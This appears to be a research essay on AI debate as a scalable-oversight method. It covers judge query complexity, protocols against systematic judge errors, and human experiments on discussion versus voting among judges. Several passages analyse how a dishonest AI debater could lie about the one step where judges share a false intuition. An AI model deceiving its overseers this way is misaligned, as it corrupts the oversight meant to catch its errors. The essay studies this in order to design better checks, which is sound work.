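A judge might start with a probability of 0.75 that an answer is correct, then search for errors and find none. If searches miss only one error in five, the probability rises to 0.94, and the extra confidence is justified. If they miss nine in ten, it rises only to 0.77. Domain experts thought that only 39 per cent of the research suggestions for the wrong answers were likely to point a non-expert in the right direction, so many searches probably had little chance of success.

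Hearing both sides may help judges, but the evidence is weak. In preliminary work with 192 people and an older model, participants who saw arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for those who did not. Each person answered only four questions, so the gap could be due to chance. In the main study nobody argued against GPT-4, and Recchia and colleagues say that we can conclude little about fuller debates from their results. In a fuller debate, the opponent can tell the judge where to look for the error, whereas participants who searched for it in the study had to guess.

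With the coin, confirmation bias would start from the judge's everyday experience instead of an AI's reputation. A search for "force of the throw" will find plenty of pages that use the phrase, so twenty minutes of searching could leave the judge more certain that the upward force exists.

### How few checks a debate needs

The judge may need very few checks if the opponent says where to look. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how few are needed in an idealised model. Let *f* be a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits. Two debaters who both know the input take turns writing messages. The judge then reads *ℓ* bits from the input and the transcript, choosing each one based on those already read. The *Debate Query Complexity* of *f*, written DQC(*f*), is the smallest *ℓ* for which the honest debater can win whatever the opponent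 does. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the transcript can be any length.

Their main tool is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of *s* simple logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts the whole calculation or points to one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs. Hence

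DQC(*f*) ≤ log₂ *s* + 3

With eight gates, for example, Bob's pointer has three bits. The judge follows it to a gate that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice has written 1 as the output, but the inputs are 1 and 0, so she loses. The judge has read six bits, three for the pointer and three for the gate's inputs and output.

| Gates in the calculation | Bits in Bob's pointer | Bits the judge reads |
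|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 13 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 23 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for any problem a debate of reasonable length can settle, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input length *n*. For an input of a million bits, they say about 20 queries are enough, however complex the problem. That figure is too optimistic, because 20 is roughly log₂ of a million, the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. For a calculation with a trillion gates, their bound is 43 bits, which is still very little for a judge to read.

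A human judge saves more work than the bit count suggests, because most of those bits only specify where to look. The only substantive judgement is whether a single step follows from two others. A judge with ten minutes could spend nearly all of it on that step instead of a few seconds on each of a hundred steps. This is a good theoretical reason to value checking a step over reading for longer.

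Step-by-step verification depends on two assumptions. The first is that the problem can be broken into small steps. *The limits of AI safety via debate* warns that some ideas may not break into parts that a judge can verify in a reasonable time. The second is that the judge checks the step correctly. A judge is unlikely to make a mistake when checking a logic gate, but in the coin debate the judge may see no error even when Bob points to exactly the right place.

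A lying debater can also choose which step to lie about. If judges are reliable on 99 steps but share a false intuition about the hundredth, the debater does best to lie about that one. Checking fewer steps then makes the problem worse, because the whole verdict depends on the one step where the judge is wrong.

### When the judge's check may be wrong

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a rule for debates where human answers are wrong on at most a small share *ε* of questions, but nobody knows which. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. Bob may mark up to a share *ε* of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers with his own. If Alice is defending the upward force and the judge's intuition supports her, Bob can mark the question about whether motion needs a push and correct the answer. With ideal debaters, Alice can win only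 if her argument would still hold with errors in any such small set of questions.

Under this rule, a true claim that rests on a single judgement can lose too. The rule also doesn't specify which questions to count when measuring how often judges are wrong. Judges might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions people normally ask, but if debaters learn to steer half of their debates towards that 1 per cent, judges will be wrong half of the time. In a comment on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could measure *ε* without an answer key. One reply is that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers. Slow judgements might therefore be most valuable as a way of measuring how often quick ones fail.

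*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) instead limits how much a verdict may depend on any single claim. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least one-sixth of all the papers. Checking one paper at random from her two-thirds then has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of exposing her. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper is enough to change the result, and a random check would probably miss it. Under the paper's protocol, her opponent, Bob, can object that this argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

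If each check has a one-in-four chance of catching a lying Alice, eleven checks catch her about 96 per cent of the time. But the proof defines the human's answer to each final question as correct, so the protocol relaxes only part of the assumption. If the judge makes random mistakes on 5 per cent of checks, and one apparent lie is enough to lose, an honest Alice would lose 43 per cent of the time over eleven checks. Counting her failures, instead of stopping at the first, would distinguish a 5 per cent failure rate from a 25 per cent one fairly well over enough checks. It would not help against a false intuition that affects many of the checks in the same way.

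The coin debate also shows how strict the limit is. The honest debater's case has seven steps, all of which must be true. By Li and colleagues' measure, an argument of this form has a sensitivity of seven, while the example with two-thirds of the papers has a sensitivity of four. If the limit were four, the honest debater would have to replace the chain with several independent pieces of evidence.

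### A check that could expose the false force

A video of the throw provides evidence that does not depend on whether the upward force feels real. It shows the coin's height in each frame, so an assistant or a program can calculate the coin's speed. If gravity alone acts on the coin after it leaves the hand, the coin slows by about 0.98 metres per second every tenth of a second as it rises.

| Time after release | Upward speed |
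|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | 4.00 m/s |
| 0.1 seconds | 3.02 m/s |
| 0.2 seconds | 2.04 m/s |
| 0.3 seconds | 1.06 m/s |
| 0.4 seconds | 0.08 m/s |

By Newton's second law, the total force on the coin is its mass *m* times its acceleration. If the coin slows at a rate *a*, any upward force *F* must satisfy *mg* − *F* = *ma*, so

*F* = *m*(*g* − *a*)

The measured rate is 9.8 metres per second every second, which equals *g*, so *F* is zero. Even if the measurement were off by 0.3, the force could be at most about 3 per cent of the coin's weight, but the dishonest debater's argument requires a force greater than the weight.

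The judge only has to compare two numbers, but must first accept Newton's second law. Many people associate force with speed rather than with change in speed, and a judge who does so could still read the table as showing a force that is fading away. Both debaters should therefore say whether they accept the law before anyone shows the measurements. If the dishonest debater accepts it, the measurements refute the claim of an upward force. If not, the dispute is about what "force" means in physics, which a certified textbook quote can settle.

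Asking the judge for a prediction before showing the video could make the result harder to ignore. It would be better to ask how the coin loses speed, at a steady rate or slowly at first and then faster, than to ask for a first verdict, as is usual. A first verdict here would only record the judge's intuition and might make it harder to give up. A judge who imagines a fading upward force may well expect the second pattern, and will then see in the video that the coin slows at a steady rate.

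### A minute of checking and a minute of reading

Checking a claim also takes time that the judge could spend reading. In the coin debate, the judge needs 54 seconds to read the four statements, which is nearly all of the first minute. With a second minute, the judge could reread everything or check one claim.

In the earlier model of the judging window, with a debate that favours the truth (*v* = 0.5) and one unit of time standing for a minute, a second minute of reading and thinking raises the chance of a correct verdict from 0.31 to 0.50. Suppose that checking a decisive claim leads to the right verdict 90 per cent of the time, and that checking anything else leaves the chance at 0.31. If the judge picks a decisive claim with probability *c*, the chance of a correct verdict is

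0.9*c* + 0.31(1 − *c*)

This exceeds 0.50 when *c* is greater than about 0.32. If an irrelevant check also misleads the judge, as it often misled the smaller model, and lowers the chance to 0.20, *c* must exceed 0.43. These numbers are invented, but they show that the choice of claim can matter as much as the reliability of the source.

Easy checks have some experimental support. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced reliance on a wrong AI only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem. Comparing two speeds on a screen meets that condition, but twenty minutes of research into the law of evidence probably does not.

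No published experiment appears to have given some human debate judges a minute to check a claim and others a minute to reread. Researchers could do this with finished debates about counterintuitive questions. In the checking group, half of the judges would choose which claim to check, and the honest debater would choose for the other half. If the judges whose claim was chosen for them did much better than those who chose their own, the difficulty would be knowing what to check. If neither checking group did better than the judges who reread, the problem would more likely be that judges do not believe the result of the check.

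## Discussion and voting among several judges

Extra judging time can also be used to add judges. Three people could read a debate and discuss it, or a larger number could read it alone and vote. Each minute of discussion takes a minute from every judge in the group. Suppose a judge needs two and a half minutes to read a debate and one more to decide. Three judges who also talk for five minutes use 25.5 minutes of paid time in total, which would be enough for seven judges working alone.

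### A debate followed by a chat

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (true) or only funded research into them and then lost interest (false). Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed is more likely to choose the false statement.

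Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific statements. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Participants read the debate and answered again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single adviser instead. About 690 people took part, and the researchers kept 507 judgements after excluding people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

| Condition | Judges | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
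|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

(The judges in these five rows add up to 493.)

Of the 92 single judges, 19 went from wrong to right after the debate and four went from right to wrong. This difference is unlikely to be chance, but the group happened to start with low accuracy. Pooling it with the two discussion groups, who had read the same kind of debate, gives a smaller gain in accuracy, from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

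The discussions took place in a text chat, with two to four judges and a coordinator who encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the chat after 3 to 10 minutes. Seven of the 127 judges abandoned a right answer during the chat and six abandoned a wrong one. The other 114 kept their answer, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Carro and colleagues did not assign groups to shorter or longer discussions, so their results can't show whether ten minutes works better than three. They also had no group that spent the same time rereading the debate instead of discussing it. They chose unfamiliar topics partly because people hold weaker beliefs about them, whereas a judge of the coin debate may have believed the wrong theory since childhood.

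### What a majority vote does to accuracy

Suppose three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives

P(majority correct) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three judges vote independently and each is correct with probability *p*, the majority is correct with probability 0.69 when *p* = 0.63, which is roughly the accuracy of the judges in the discussion groups after the debate. When *p* = 0.40, the majority is correct with probability 0.35.

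| Accuracy of one judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Voting therefore exaggerates whatever tendency the judges already have. When most of them share a false intuition, the majority is wrong more often than a single judge, and adding judges increases the error rate further. The honest debater's expected reward, 2*p* − 1, rises from 0.26 with one judge to 0.38 with three in the 0.63 row, but falls from −0.20 to −0.30 in the 0.40 row.

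Average accuracy can hide the fact that voting makes judgments worse on harder questions. If judges are right 80 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 40 per cent on the other half, a majority vote among three raises overall accuracy from 60 to 62 per cent but lowers accuracy on the harder half from 40 to 35 per cent.

The formula also assumes independent errors, but judges of the same debate read the same transcript. If the honest debater explains a point badly, all three may miss it. As a rough model, suppose that in half the debates something in the transcript leads all three judges to the same answer, and in the other half they decide independently. At *p* = 0.63, the majority is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.66, so the vote gains three points instead of six. Recruiting judges with different backgrounds might make their errors less alike. Carro and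 colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that diverse juries could, for this reason, protect debate from systematic judging errors.

### Votes that nobody cast

No group in the human experiments voted. Carro and colleagues took judgements they had already collected, formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and counted the answer each person had given before any discussion. They also calculated a second vote, weighting each person's answer by their stated confidence, so that a judge who is 90 per cent confident outvotes two who are 40 and 30 per cent confident.

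| Groups | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, all 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote, all 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Weighted vote, 36 groups where most members began with the true general belief | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| Weighted vote, 36 groups where most members began with the false one | 19.4% | 44.4% |

The rise from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent compares group votes before and after a debate, so most of it is the effect of the debate. To estimate what voting added, we can compare the groups with single judges. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, 58.6 per cent of individuals were right after the debate. A simple majority did about four percentage points better, and a weighted vote about seven. This comparison is approximate because the groups included only 216 of those 324 people. The weighted vote gave the right answer in 47 groups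 and the simple majority in 45, so the difference between them is also very small.

The results also fit the arithmetic of majority voting in that voting helped only the groups made up mostly of people who began with the true general belief. About 70 per cent of individuals who began with that belief were right after the debate, and groups made up mostly of them reached 83 per cent by simple majority. Among individuals who began with the false belief, about 44 per cent were right, and groups made up mostly of them reached only 42 per cent.

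Weighting votes by confidence works if confident judges are right more often, as they were in this experiment. Among the single judges and the human discussion groups, accuracy after the debate was 61 per cent overall and 74 per cent among people who were at least 75 per cent confident. But if most judges feel sure that something is pushing the coin up, a weighted vote gives the few who doubt it even less influence than a simple majority vote would.

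### When one person can show the others

Discussion does much better on problems where a person who has the answer can prove it. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) used two such puzzles. In one, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John. Paul is married and John is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they aren't told whether Linda is married. The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at John, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her.

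The researchers gave the puzzles to 226 first-year students in 12 groups averaging 19 people. Everyone worked alone for several minutes. In half of the groups, students then discussed their answers with their neighbours, while in the other half they could only look at their neighbours' answers in silence. The right answer spread quickly in the discussing groups, even when only 2 people out of 14 or 3 out of 24 had it at the start. In the silent groups, seeing other people's answers did not speed up improvement. Most of the students who were wrong had been very confident, and their most common confidence rating was 10 out of 10.

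Further online experiments with the same puzzle tested the effect of an argument separately from the effect of its source. About half of the people who had started with the intuitive answer switched after reading one complete written argument. When participants instead learned that 45 out of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes", nobody who had started with the intuitive answer switched. An announcement by the experimenters that "yes" was correct persuaded 39 per cent, and the same announcement with an argument persuaded 78 per cent.

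Trouche, Sander and Mercier reach a similar conclusion in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They gave individuals arguments against their own answers to problems of this kind, and many switched to the correct answer. Much of this evidence comes from the same few researchers and puzzles.

If one person with the right answer always convinces the others, a group of *n* people fails only when nobody has it, so

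P(group correct) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of people who start with the right answer | Majority vote of three | Discussion in which one correct member always convinces the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

In the first row, voting halves the chance of a right answer and discussion more than doubles it. When most people get a problem wrong but a few can prove the right answer, discussion is a much better use of time than voting.

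The debate judges' accuracy after discussion was far below the figures in the last column. After the debate, 63 per cent of them were right, so discussion in groups of three would have raised accuracy to about 95 per cent if correct members had always won the others over. Instead, it stayed at 62 per cent, probably because these judges had no way to prove their answers. Nobody can work out from shared premises whether the United States banned supersonic flights, and a judge who believed the honest debater could only repeat what everyone had read.

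### A minute of talk in an auditorium

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, found that discussion helped on factual questions too. At a public event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people wrote down estimates of eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had up to 60 seconds per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again on their own.

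The average of four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On questions that nobody had discussed, averages of the second answers improved by less than 3 per cent, so a second chance to think does not explain the difference.

Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If most people guess too low, the average of a thousand guesses will be too low as well. Discussion removed some of this shared error, so the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first answers. But one or two group answers were no better than the average of the same 5 or 10 people's first estimates. The advantage appeared only when Navajas and colleagues combined the answers of at least three groups, because discussion made people within a group more alike and the groups more different from one another. This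 is a reason to have debate judges hold several small, separate discussions rather than a single large one.

One minute of talk may have helped here because the people in the auditorium were hearing each other's reasons for the first time, and one member might know the height of a nearby building. Several minutes did nothing for the debate judges, perhaps because they had already read three rounds of arguments from both sides and a conversation had less to add. An estimate can also get closer to the truth without being right, while a verdict for one of two debaters either changes or doesn't. Having judges report probabilities would let an experimenter measure smaller changes.

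### Panels of model judges

Carro and colleagues found more conformity in a separate test with language models as judges. Each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, two instructed to hold one general belief and the third to hold the opposite. When the panel discussed a debate without having to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 per cent of the time, and those in the majority 8 per cent. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54 and 5 per cent, and discussion lowered the panels' accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent.

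Judges in the minority gave up a right answer somewhat more often than they corrected a wrong one, although this difference could be due to chance. Discussion did improve accuracy, from 58 to 64 per cent, in panels of seven that mixed different models and gave each judge a different persona. These models' beliefs came from a prompt, and the models may give in more easily than people do. The result matters mainly to developers who plan to replace human judges with several copies of one model.

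### Splitting the time between votes and talk

The coin debate falls between the puzzle and the question about supersonic flights. A judge who understands the honest debater can give the others a reason as well as a verdict, perhaps by asking what is touching the coin. But that reasoning depends on the claim that a moving object needs no push, which the other judges doubt, while the puzzle depends on Linda being either married or not, which everyone accepts. Claidière and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles may not be counterintuitive in the same way as major scientific ideas.

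If none of the judges understands the point, discussion is likely to strengthen the error. In one of the student groups, nobody had the right answer before or after the discussion. Three judges who all believe in the upward force can give each other examples of things that stop when nobody pushes them, and each may become more confident. However, Navajas and colleagues cite classroom research by Smith and colleagues (2009) as evidence that a group can reach the right answer even when no member knew it beforehand.

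Mercier and Claidière point out in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* that majority voting relies on diverse and independent opinions, and that discussion tends to reduce both. Judges who will also vote should therefore do so privately before discussing the debate.

After voting separately, judges could discuss only the debates on which they disagree. Mercier argues that reasoning works better the more opinions conflict, because people then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments and less producing them. If three independent judges are each right 63 per cent of the time, about 30 per cent of their votes would be unanimous and need no discussion. On a question that only one judge in five gets right, 51 per cent of groups of three would be unanimously wrong. Discussion would rarely lead those groups to the correct verdict, since no member could show the others the answer, but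 their agreement would look like strong evidence to anyone who saw only the votes.
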